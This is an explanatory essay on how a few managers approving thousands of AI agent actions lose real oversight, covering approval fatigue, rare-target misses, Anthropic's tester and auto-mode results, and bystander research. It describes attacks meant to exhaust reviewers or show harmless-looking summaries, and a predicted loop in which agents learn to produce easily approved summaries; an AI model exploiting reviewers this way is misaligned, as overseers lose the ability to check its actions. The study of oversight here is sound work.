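# Diffusion of responsibility when a few managers sign off on thousands of AI agent actions

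## What managers sign when AI agents do the work

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each person in a group to feel less responsible for an outcome, and to do less about it, when others could also act. Companies have always had some of it because they divide the work of deciding and checking. For example, one employee prepares a payment, a manager approves it, and an auditor looks at a sample of payments months later. AI agents now prepare and carry out a growing share of the work, while people still approve it. A few managers may formally approve thousands of actions a day that they did not take and mostly did not see.

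When an AI agent's action does harm after a manager has signed off on it, the records will show the manager's name. That could mean that somebody is accountable for the harm, or only that the company has somebody to blame. Telling the two apart requires care with words that people use loosely, starting with "agent" and "approve".

### Agents, actions and supervisors

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. An agent with access to a mail account can send an email itself, whereas a chatbot only drafts it for the user to send. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, then repeatedly picks a tool and gets back the result until it finishes the task or reaches a point where the agent's settings require a person's permission.

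The number of actions an agent takes depends on how finely the log divides its work. To pay a supplier's invoice, an agent might open the email, read the bill, look up the supplier, compare the bill with the purchase order, enter the amount in the ledger and instruct the bank. A detailed log might show sixty steps, and a coarse one might show only "invoice paid". Of the six steps listed here, only the last two change anything outside the agent's own workings. For questions of responsibility, the useful unit is a step that has an outside effect and that somebody could have refused, such as a payment, a changed record or a message to a customer. A sign-off is a person's recorded approval of one such action, of a batch of them, or of a rule under which an agent takes them. The approver is the person whose sign-off the company requires, here usually a manager.

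Companies have managers oversee AI agents in roughly three ways. The first is to have a manager approve each action, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". The agent prepares a payment, and the money moves only after the manager clicks to approve it. The second is to have a human "on the loop". The agent pays without asking, while the manager follows a list of payments on a screen and can halt one or shut the agent down. The third is to have the manager approve rules in advance. The manager agrees, say, that an agent may pay any bill under £5,000 that matches a purchase order, and after that sees individual payments only by looking for them.

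These three arrangements differ most in what happens when the manager stops paying attention. If every action needs approval and the manager goes home, work piles up and people notice within the hour. If the manager stays but approves everything without reading it, all the actions go through and the log looks the same as a careful manager's. If the manager is only monitoring the agents and stops watching, nothing shows the lapse until something goes wrong. With a rule, attention matters mainly on the day the manager agrees to it, and a mistake made that day repeats in every case the rule covers. Many companies mix the three, for example by using a rule for small payments and individual approval for large ones.

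### How much work one supervisor now has

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, which studied its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. In the research departments the ratio was nineteen to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean-language summary by 박정환 that sets out the methods behind the numbers.

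The "six to one" ratio compares agent hours with employee hours. For employees, Wilmers and colleagues multiplied headcount by forty hours a week. For agents, they added up the time in sessions that employees had started themselves, including the time of any helper agents and excluding waits of more than half an hour. Three agents that each work for an hour therefore count as three hours. The ratio is equivalent to every employee having six agents at work throughout the working week. It measures how much activity there is to supervise and is a poor guide to how much more the company gets done.

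The August ratio of six is also an undercount. It covers only agents under an employee's direction, and Anthropic runs others that no employee directs from moment to moment, so the full ratio must have been higher. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, explains this difference and notes that the two kinds of agents together first passed human hours in March 2026. A summary of an earlier Anthropic study, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (December 2025), records that most employees could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. The two studies measured different things, so the size of the change can't be calculated from them, but delegation to AI clearly increased.

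Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents produce. They converted the agents' output from tokens, the fragments of text that AI models produce, into words at about three-quarters of a word per token, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week. In the commentary *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026), a software engineer who writes about system failures, gives the breakdown by department. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours a week, legal and policy staff 26, and finance and accounting staff 43, which is more than a forty-hour week. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours a week, though a week has only 168.

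At 250 words a minute, 43 hours of reading is about 645,000 words, so someone in the finance department would have to read more than the length of *War and Peace* every week before doing anything else. Good supervision might take less time than this, because much of what an agent writes is running commentary that nobody needs in order to judge the result, or more, because 250 words a minute is a pace for ordinary prose and people compare a bill with a contract far more slowly. The figures therefore don't show how long good supervision would take, but they do show that the person in charge of a department at the top of the range can't have read everything.

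When managers are short of attention, agents wait. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, a Fortune article whose title quotes an Anthropic employee, reports that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person's input. An engineer from the study, quoted by Hochstein, compared the agents to children who raise the same alarm over a juice box as over a bleeding finger. A manager with forty open requests therefore has to use some attention just to decide which ones deserve more.

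Waiting also puts pressure on whoever does the checking. An agent sits idle while a manager reads its request, so a company that tracks output will find that careful review is its biggest delay. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not, since an idle agent costs far less than an idle employee. But people who read that "human attention is the bottleneck" may still try to remove human review.

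Employees at Anthropic write instructions for agents, plan and review their work, and build screens to monitor them, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work." Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' sessions with Claude, though the measure is coarse because it relies on an automatic classifier that sorted 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. As part of this work, employees have handed some supervision to software by having one agent review another's output and building an agent to sort requests from other agents. A manager who supervises this way may know about the work mainly through another layer of AI, which affects how much knowledge of the work their signature can show.

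None of this shows that agents do worse work than people. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* describes a comparison of agent-written and hand-typed code from the same person, in the same month and the same part of the company's software. Colleagues later deleted or reversed both kinds at the same rate. But the number of code changes per engineer had grown to 5.1 times its December 2025 level, and if the error rate stays the same, the number of errors to find also grows about fivefold. The comparison also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, and people have little capacity to look for them.

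Anthropic is not a typical employer, since it makes the agents and tripled in size within a year. Wilmers and colleagues present it as a possible leading indicator for other companies. Google DeepMind, in its safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also found that parts of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". "Involved" could mean anything from a week of close direction to a one-line instruction. The finding is therefore consistent with Anthropic's numbers, because a person can contribute to every piece of work and still spend very little time on each.

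Reliable counts of agents per manager in ordinary companies are scarce, and the nearest substitutes measure how much of the work AI does. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. With fewer new colleagues and more work done by agents, each remaining person should have more to oversee, though the interviews do not measure how much more.

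The evidence is better on how people and agents divide decisions. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, its programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. According to the summary in Hamamoto's *An Introduction to Agent Engineering* (2026), people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do), and the AI made about 80% of the execution decisions (how to do it). This division of labour is sensible, and most managers have always worked with staff this way. But a person who approves "pay this month's suppliers" has approved a purpose, while any harm will often lie in the details of how the agent carried it out.

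### What a manager does by signing

People speak of a signature as if it were one act. A manager who signs may be doing up to four separate things.

At its simplest, a signature permits an action that could not go ahead without it. A parent who signs a school trip form gives this kind of permission without having inspected the coach. A signature may also certify that a check took place. A surveyor who signs a roof report confirms that someone competent inspected the roof, but does not authorize any action. Or the signer may accept a duty to answer for what happens, as a newspaper editor does for every article, including those the editor never read. Finally, a signature may create legal liability. Someone who guarantees another person's loan must pay if the borrower does not, however little the guarantor knew about the borrower's finances.

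A manager's signature can give permission, certify a fact, accept a duty to answer for the work, or create liability. It can do any of these without the others, and each can fail in a different way. Permission can be unwise but not false. A certificate that a roof has been inspected is false if the signer did not look at it, even if the roof turns out to be sound. A duty to answer has no effect if nobody ever asks the signer to explain. Liability depends on the law and on contracts, and a signer may incur it without meaning to. Some statutes attach personal duties to the signatures of particular senior managers.

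Clicking an approval button in agent software gives permission by design, because the agent waits until someone clicks. Whether the click also certifies a check depends on whether the manager looked, and a duty to answer requires someone in the company who will ask. A company can leave both points vague and still show an auditor a complete log of approvals. Public statements about human approval can be vague in the same way. In April 2026, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it, according to EconoTimes. The public can learn from this that engineers gave permission, but not how much they checked.

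Four more terms describe what can follow when things go wrong. Moral responsibility means that it is fitting to praise or blame a person for an outcome, and it normally requires some control over the outcome and some knowledge of what was going on. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or undergo punishment. Blame is the act of holding a person at fault, rightly or wrongly, through a reprimand, a dismissal or just in conversation.

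All four can fall on different parties after a single mistake. Suppose a fraudster poses as a company's supplier and sends new bank details. An agent updates the record and pays £40,000 into the fraudster's account. A month earlier, an engineer had switched off the step in which someone phones the supplier to confirm such changes, because it slowed the agents down, and had told nobody. A manager had approved the payment from a screen that showed the right supplier and amount but did not show that the account was new.

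Within the company, the engineer carries most of the moral responsibility, having had both the control and the knowledge. The finance director is accountable for the loss and has to explain it to the board, despite never having heard of the telephone step. The company is liable because it still owes the real supplier £40,000. The manager gets the blame because colleagues see the manager's name when they open the record of the payment.

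### Three managers and 6,000 actions

An invented company can illustrate these distinctions with numbers. Each working day, its AI agents take 6,000 actions that require approval, such as paying bills, changing ledger entries and writing to suppliers. Three finance managers approve them, and each has six hours a day for review, or 18 hours in total. Twelve of the 6,000 actions are harmful. They include a duplicate payment, a transfer to a fraudster and a message that cancels an order the company needs. If the managers share the work equally, each approves 2,000 actions a day, of which four on average are harmful.

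Finance is a plausible setting for managers to sign off on work done by AI agents. Gradient Flow's *The Agentic Sweet Spot* identifies financial operations and contract management as fields that agents can enter after programming, because both already use strict rules, standard templates and mature systems. According to the article, programming came first because a programmer can run a test, see at once whether the code works, and roll back a mistake. A finance manager is less able to check the work or reverse mistakes, since no test shows that a bank account belongs to the wrong person, and money sent there cannot always be recovered.

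The managers do not know that 12 of the actions are harmful, or which ones they are. One action in 500 is harmful, and it looks much like the other 499. It may come to light months later, when a supplier complains or the auditor happens to sample it. The managers also pay less attention to the last request of the day than to the first.

By evening the log shows 6,000 approvals, each with a name and a time. Each one is a real permission, since no action went ahead without approval. The company's directors, its auditors and, after a bad enough loss, a court will probably treat the approvals as more than permissions. Do the three managers' signatures make anyone accountable for the twelve harmful actions?

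## How much checking a signature can contain

A manager can have the right to decide something and still have little control over what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". A finance manager has formal authority over every payment that needs their approval. If they approve whatever arrives, the person or software that prepared the payments has the real authority.

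### Why an overloaded superior says yes

Aghion and Tirole's model has a superior and a subordinate. (Economists call them principal and agent, a usage unrelated to AI agents.) The company can carry out one of several projects, or none. All the projects look alike until somebody investigates. The superior's favourite would earn a profit of B, while the subordinate's favourite would bring the subordinate a private benefit, such as an easier job or better career prospects. For each of them, at least one project would be very bad, so neither would pick one blindly.

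The superior and the subordinate can both investigate the projects, which takes effort. The superior learns everything about the projects with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate does the same with probability e. The subordinate then proposes a project and the superior decides.

A superior who has learned the facts picks the best project, whatever the subordinate proposed. A superior who has learned nothing can pick a different project and risk disaster, do nothing and earn zero, or accept the proposal. Accepting earns αB on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how well the subordinate's favourite serves the superior. As long as α is above zero, accepting is the best choice. In the model, then, a superior who approves blindly is responding sensibly to ignorance. The superior's expected payoff is

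E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of investigating. The first term covers the times when the superior knows enough to choose, and the second covers the times when the superior approves a proposal blindly. The superior goes on investigating until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in, which happens when

(1 − αe)·B = g′(E).

The left side is what knowledge is worth to the superior. Suppose B is £100 and the subordinate always has a proposal ready, as an AI agent usually does, so e is 1. If α is 0.9, blind approval earns £90 on average and an informed choice earns £100, so the knowledge is worth £10. If the agent improves and α rises to 0.99, it is worth £1. A manager therefore has less reason to check as the agent improves, although any single bad proposal can do as much damage as before.

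Aghion and Tirole then give the superior m subordinates instead of one. The cost of investigating now depends on the superior's total effort, and the condition becomes (1 − αe)·B = g′(mE). As m grows, E, the effort per subordinate, has to fall. The superior can still overrule anybody, but is less and less likely to know when to. Urgency also reduces investigation. If a product will soon be obsolete, each day of investigation costs sales, so the superior investigates for less time, and with a high enough α does not investigate at all. A manager faces similar pressure when an AI agent sits idle until someone answers.

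Aghion and Tirole say one reason for a superior to keep formal authority, even if it is seldom used, is that some proposals could be disastrous. Without that risk, the superior might as well hand over the right to decide. They also note that an uninformed superior can use this authority without investigating. If some projects would lose money, the superior can refuse to sign until the subordinate proves that the proposed project isn't one of them. A finance manager could likewise refuse any payment that arrives without evidence that the bank account belongs to the supplier. This takes much less time than investigating the payment, if the manager can trust the evidence.

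The best-run firm in their model always overloads its superiors, because subordinates who expect their boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects, and a boss who is too busy to interfere gets more initiative from them. This probably doesn't apply to AI agents, since nothing suggests that an agent prepares invoices less carefully because a manager might refuse them. A company that overloads its managers with agents' requests loses control, as in the model, and gets more work done but no extra initiative.

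### Ten seconds per action

In the invented company, three managers have a combined 18 hours a day to approve 6,000 actions, or 10.8 seconds for each action. In that time, a manager can read a supplier's name and an amount, and perhaps see whether a required document is attached. The manager doesn't have time to open the bill, compare it with the order and look up the history of the bank account.

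If a proper check takes three minutes, the managers can check 360 actions a day, or 6% of the total. Checking all 6,000 would take 300 hours of work and require fifty managers instead of three. If they choose the 360 at random and never make a mistake, they will find an average of 0.72 harmful actions a day, out of 12, and they will have to approve the other 5,640 actions in bulk. They would do better by concentrating on large payments and new bank accounts, but they would then depend on whoever or whatever sorts the requests.

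Short checks can still catch many unrequested actions under the right conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant helping with a trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants spent 142 seconds on the whole task, just under eight seconds per action, and blocked 59.6% of the seven. They most often missed a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which some people might well have welcomed. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%.

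Yan's participants had two advantages over the three managers. Every request described in plain language what the assistant was about to do, and more than a third of the requests should have been refused. Real approval screens are often less clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically, for instance with a "YOLO mode" that stops the agent from asking. In 31, the screen showed a command but not its effect. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the file. A payment screen has the same defect if it shows the right supplier but hides last week's change of bank account.

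### What 1,053 testers let through

The largest direct test of approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with its programming agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation was about. The agent asked them for permission to run one command after another. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

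Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", a separate AI model that judges each action before the agent carries it out. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. In 800 cases it blocked a command the tester had approved, and in only six did the tester refuse one that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, 110 commands got past both. If the testers had reviewed everything auto mode let through, the catch rate would have risen from 89% to 89.6%.

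Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different stages. If hurried testers were more likely to reach their fiftieth request, part of the drop reflects which testers got that far.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it sells the product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted that people who face constant requests will not behave safely, but pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode missed and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its defences against hidden malicious instructions.

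The different catch rates have very different consequences for the 12 harmful actions in the invented company.

| Catch rate applied to the 12 harmful actions | Share caught | Expected number stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more requests (Anthropic) | about 5% | 0.6 |
| Flawless three-minute checks of 360 random actions | 6% | 0.7 |
| All testers (Anthropic) | 13.6% | 1.6 |
| Testers early in a session (Anthropic) | about 17% | 2.0 |
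| People approving everyday actions (Yan) | 59.6% | 7.2 |
| Auto mode on the testers' commands (Anthropic) | 89% | 10.7 |

A manager who spends 10.8 seconds on each request reaches the fiftieth after nine minutes, with another 1,950 to go. Unless breaks restore the manager's attention, the top row is the closest match to an ordinary working day. Anthropic reports no separate rate for people who have already answered a thousand requests.

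Finance managers might do better than the testers for two reasons. A manager who approves a fraudulent transfer may lose their job, whereas the testers had no money or code of their own at stake. The managers have also set aside six hours for review, while each request interrupted the testers during a programming task.

Other differences make the managers' task harder. The planted commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them and knew programming, but a transfer to a fraudster can look exactly like a transfer to a supplier. Auto mode might also lose some of its advantage, because the evidence of fraud may be in information the software can't access. The harmful actions are also rarer, at one in 500. The coding test alone doesn't show which of these differences matters most. A finance department could find out by planting its own false payments and counting how many get through.

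### Why people miss what is in front of them

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers one approval request after another. In an earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers gave this fatigue as a reason for building the automated check, and reported that users accepted 93% of requests. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when a deadline was close.

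If each request uses up some attention, asking more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two settings for the same agent, one that asks the reviewer about five actions and one that asks about hundreds. The reviewer with five requests reads them all, while the reviewer with hundreds has clicked "approve" 300 times by the time a malicious action appears, and approves that too. Attackers can exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

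Managers can also approve bad requests because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. This can happen on the first request of the morning, before they are tired. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses both automation bias and anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own. An approval screen almost guarantees anchoring because it begins with the agent's proposal. The paper also cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A finance manager might similarly rely on a green tick that shows only that two amounts match.

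People also find it hard to stay alert for something that seldom happens. In the older experiments on vigilance, participants watched for brief signals, which they could miss by looking away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts those experiments with medical screening, in which an expert can study an image as long as necessary. Approval is more like screening, since the request stays visible until someone answers it, so a manager who misses a bad payment has usually had it in view.

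People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in full view. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with mock baggage searches. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

The effect also appears in professionals at their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Cancers remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the 14 radiologists missed 30% of the planted ones. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 images in a single session, knowing they were in a study. With cancer in half the images, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in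 normal work were found by all six readers. The two settings also differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists would, if anything, have been more motivated when the cases looked like real patients.

When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one, and they stop looking sooner. They also seem to adjust to the frequency of each kind of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The 12 harmful actions make up 0.2% of the managers' 6,000. If they are split equally among four kinds, such as duplicate payments and transfers to fraudsters, each kind makes up 0.05%.

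Making people slow down doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of failed remedies, including an enforced delay before people could answer and live feedback on which parts of the image they had not yet viewed. Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. They had students search for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays, then mixed in extra displays that always contained one and told the students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the real targets. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so planted duplicate payments might do little to help managers notice a fraudulent account.

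Some evidence suggests that the problem is less deep. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they could readily avoid the resulting misses when they were able to correct themselves. A company could hold each approved payment for a few minutes so that a manager who clicked too fast can cancel it. But that only helps a manager who realises the mistake, and radiologists with no time limit had missed the seven cancers that all six readers later found.

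The rarity of harmful actions may also explain some of the gap between the results of the approval tests. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players made 409,000 decisions about an agent's commands. Players caught about two-thirds of the threats, but they knew to look for them, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Yan's participants caught about 60% of out-of-bounds actions, which made up 39% of the total. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session, without warning, and caught it 13.6% of the time. The tests differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much, but the managers' situation is closest to that of Anthropic's testers, and managers have even fewer harmful actions to find.

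### How supervising agents can weaken the supervisor

A night's sleep might repair the losses of attention described so far, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that some of the damage lasts. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise AI agents for long enough lose the abilities that supervision requires.

The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Operators hand their routine work to a machine and remain responsible for the cases it cannot handle. But they learned to deal with hard cases by doing the routine ones. As the machine takes over more of the work, they get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared for the hard cases they still have to handle.

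A manager who has paid suppliers for ten years knows roughly what each one charges, so a strange bill stands out. After two years of approving agents' payments instead, the manager may no longer know the current prices, and someone who joined last year may never have learned them. Mitchell and colleagues worry especially about beginners, because people who learn a task with an AI system from the start may never acquire the skill needed to judge its work.

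They add that the agents could make matters worse. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions, and may treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well. Tired managers approve whatever is smooth and easy to skim. If developers then train on those approvals, the next version will tend to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve quickly, and managers will examine them even less. Developers can cause this unintentionally by measuring approval when they want correct work that somebody has examined.

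Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions while it is carrying out a plan. Another is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but say that explanations can be wrong or can anchor the user's judgement, and that a tired reader may not take them in. A third is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and company policies require oversight now.

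The loss of skill is plausible for the three managers but less well established than the loss of attention. The early finding on reduced brain connectivity comes from people who wrote essays with AI help, a rather different task from approving payments. Other support comes from research on earlier kinds of automation and from developers' own accounts of boredom. The training loop is a prediction. Anthropic's test measured a fall in catch rates among people supervising an agent, but only within a session, so it can't show whether they would have caught less a year later.

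### When it makes sense to approve nearly everything

Most permission requests are harmless and should be approved, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are approving carelessly. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, and takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. In the invented company, though, a perfect approver would approve 5,988 of the 6,000 actions, or 99.8%. A manager who refused 3% would refuse 180 actions a day, at least 168 of them wrongly. Evans and colleagues similarly argue that it is usually wise to be slow to report something that hardly ever happens, though less so in cancer screening, where a miss can do so much harm.

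The approval rate is a poor guide to how well people check. The approval rates of a perfect approver and one who never reads anything differ by only 0.2 percentage points. The catch rate does separate them, but a company can't work it out from its approval log unless it also knows which actions were harmful.

A stronger version of the objection is that managers need not look at all. If a manager's time costs £60 an hour, a three-minute check costs £3. With one harmful action in 500, a perfect check pays for itself only if the average harmful action loses the company more than £1,500. A company could reasonably decide to accept losses such as a £200 duplicate payment. But if harmful actions were typically £40,000 transfers to fraudsters, each check would save £80 on average. The calculation therefore supports approving small payments unread, but not large ones.

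It is also a poor defence of the testers in Anthropic's study. The planted command was clearly dangerous to anyone who read it, so they didn't need three minutes to recognise it. Some may have decided early on that reading was a waste of time. But the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It* gave other explanations for their own repeated approvals, including habit and the need to keep work moving, and people can approve requests for these reasons without judging them safe.

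When Claude Code presents a plan for the whole task, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may examine plans more closely, or they may reject them for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe plans. It does show that the same users are willing to say no when they have an opinion about what the agent should do.

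With experience, people may also check differently, not just less. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic's data on agents in use suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be saving their attention for the moments that need it. Anthropic gave similar advice when it made auto mode the default, telling users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

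A manager who approves small payments unread may therefore be acting sensibly, and the company may be better off for it. But the manager's name in the log then shows only that the company chose to let payments of that kind through, not that anyone examined the particular payment.

### How much of the outcome comes from the approver

Real authority can be measured numerically. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) quantifies how much a person contributes to what a combined human-machine system does. This is causal responsibility, a person's actual influence on outcomes, as distinct from role responsibility, the duties that an organisation assigns.

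The measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If an outcome Z can take several values, each with probability p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

This is zero when the outcome is certain, and one bit when it is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. Let Y stand for everything the automated part of the system has gathered, worked out and recommended. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who already knows Y. In Douer and Meyer's model this remaining uncertainty can only come from the human, so they define human responsibility as

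Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent marks half of a company's bills "pay" and the other half "hold", and a manager makes the final decision. If the manager always accepts the agent's mark, the mark determines the outcome, so H(Z|Y) and the manager's responsibility are both zero. If the manager reverses 3% of the marks in each group, H(Z|Y) is about 0.19 bits, H(Z) is one bit, and the manager's responsibility is about 0.19.

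The three managers' screens show only actions the agents propose. If the managers approve every action and Z records only whether an action went ahead, Z never varies and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The formula works if Z records which action the company took, such as whom it paid and how much. The agents' proposals then completely determine the outcome, and the managers' responsibility is 0.

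The figure can be low even for a person who never tires. Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system in which a machine and a human operator each distinguish targets from other objects, using separate evidence. They assume the operator is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the machine is. When the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at this, the operator's responsibility falls below 20%, and at three times it is close to zero. The operator can overrule the machine at any time but rarely has good reason to. The operator's responsibility is the same in this model whether they must authorise each attack or can only stop it, though the model ignores the time decisions take.

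Douer and Meyer conclude that a person adds much only if they have information the machine lacks or judge better than it does. A manager can get such information by phoning the supplier to confirm a new bank account, but not by rereading the agent's summary, however carefully.

The measure has limits, some of which Douer and Meyer set out. It assumes that the system behaves the same way over time, which is not true when approvers' catch rate drops from 17% to 5%. It describes an average over many decisions, so it cannot settle who caused a particular payment. It also measures a manager's influence on decisions without regard to their quality. A manager who ignored the agents and decided every bill by tossing a coin would have a responsibility of 1, the highest possible score.

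A low score does not excuse anyone either. A night guard who sleeps through every shift has no influence on what happens in the building, but the owner can still blame the guard, who could have stayed awake. The three managers could have refused any one of the 12 harmful actions, but they could not have properly checked all 6,000 in 18 hours. Whoever gave them that workload in effect decided how much checking they could do before signing.

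## Diffusion of responsibility among people who check the same work

If one manager catches few harmful actions, a company can ask a second manager to also approve each action. Banks call this the four-eyes principle. It works only if both managers still check carefully when each knows the other will sign.

Diffusion of responsibility arises only where several people could do the same job. If two managers divide the labour, so that one checks bank accounts and the other checks amounts, the second has good reason to ignore the bank accounts. If both are supposed to check the whole payment, and each reads it less closely because the other is also checking it, responsibility has diffused. A company can find out which it has by asking both managers, before anything goes wrong, whose job it is to notice a changed bank account. If they have divided the labour, both will name the same person.

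The three managers in the invented company split the 6,000 daily actions between them. Each payment has one approver, so responsibility for it can't diffuse among the three. Responsibility could diffuse if they worked from a shared queue, where a manager can leave an awkward request for a colleague, or if the company required two signatures.

### People who overhear an emergency

The idea comes from research on bystanders. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other participants each student heard were recordings. One of them mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't tell what anyone else was doing about it. Students believed that either nobody else, one other person or four other people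 could hear the seizure.

| Other people the student believed were listening | Students who sought help before the victim's voice cut out | Average time taken | Chance that at least one listener would seek help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula for the chance that someone in a group acts, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance that one listener acts and n is the number of listeners. By the time the voice cut out, the victim would have been about as likely to get help from five listeners as from one, but the five would have been slower. After 45 seconds, the chance of help from a lone listener was about 50%, while none of the students who believed that four others were listening had acted.

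Darley and Latané suggest three reasons for this. The duty to help no longer falls on one person, any blame for doing nothing is shared, and each listener can assume that someone else is already helping. The students who stayed in their rooms don't seem to have been indifferent, since many had trembling hands and asked afterwards if the victim was all right. They also said that the presence of others hadn't affected them. A manager who claims to check just as carefully when a colleague will also sign may therefore be sincere but wrong.

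Later research confirmed the effect on individuals but found it modest. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller in dangerous situations, which fits the theory that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly.

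A victim can be more likely to get help from a larger group even if each person in it is less likely to act. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander tried to calm things down in 90.9% of them, and each extra bystander raised the odds that somebody would. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in. The recordings can't show how those people would have behaved alone.

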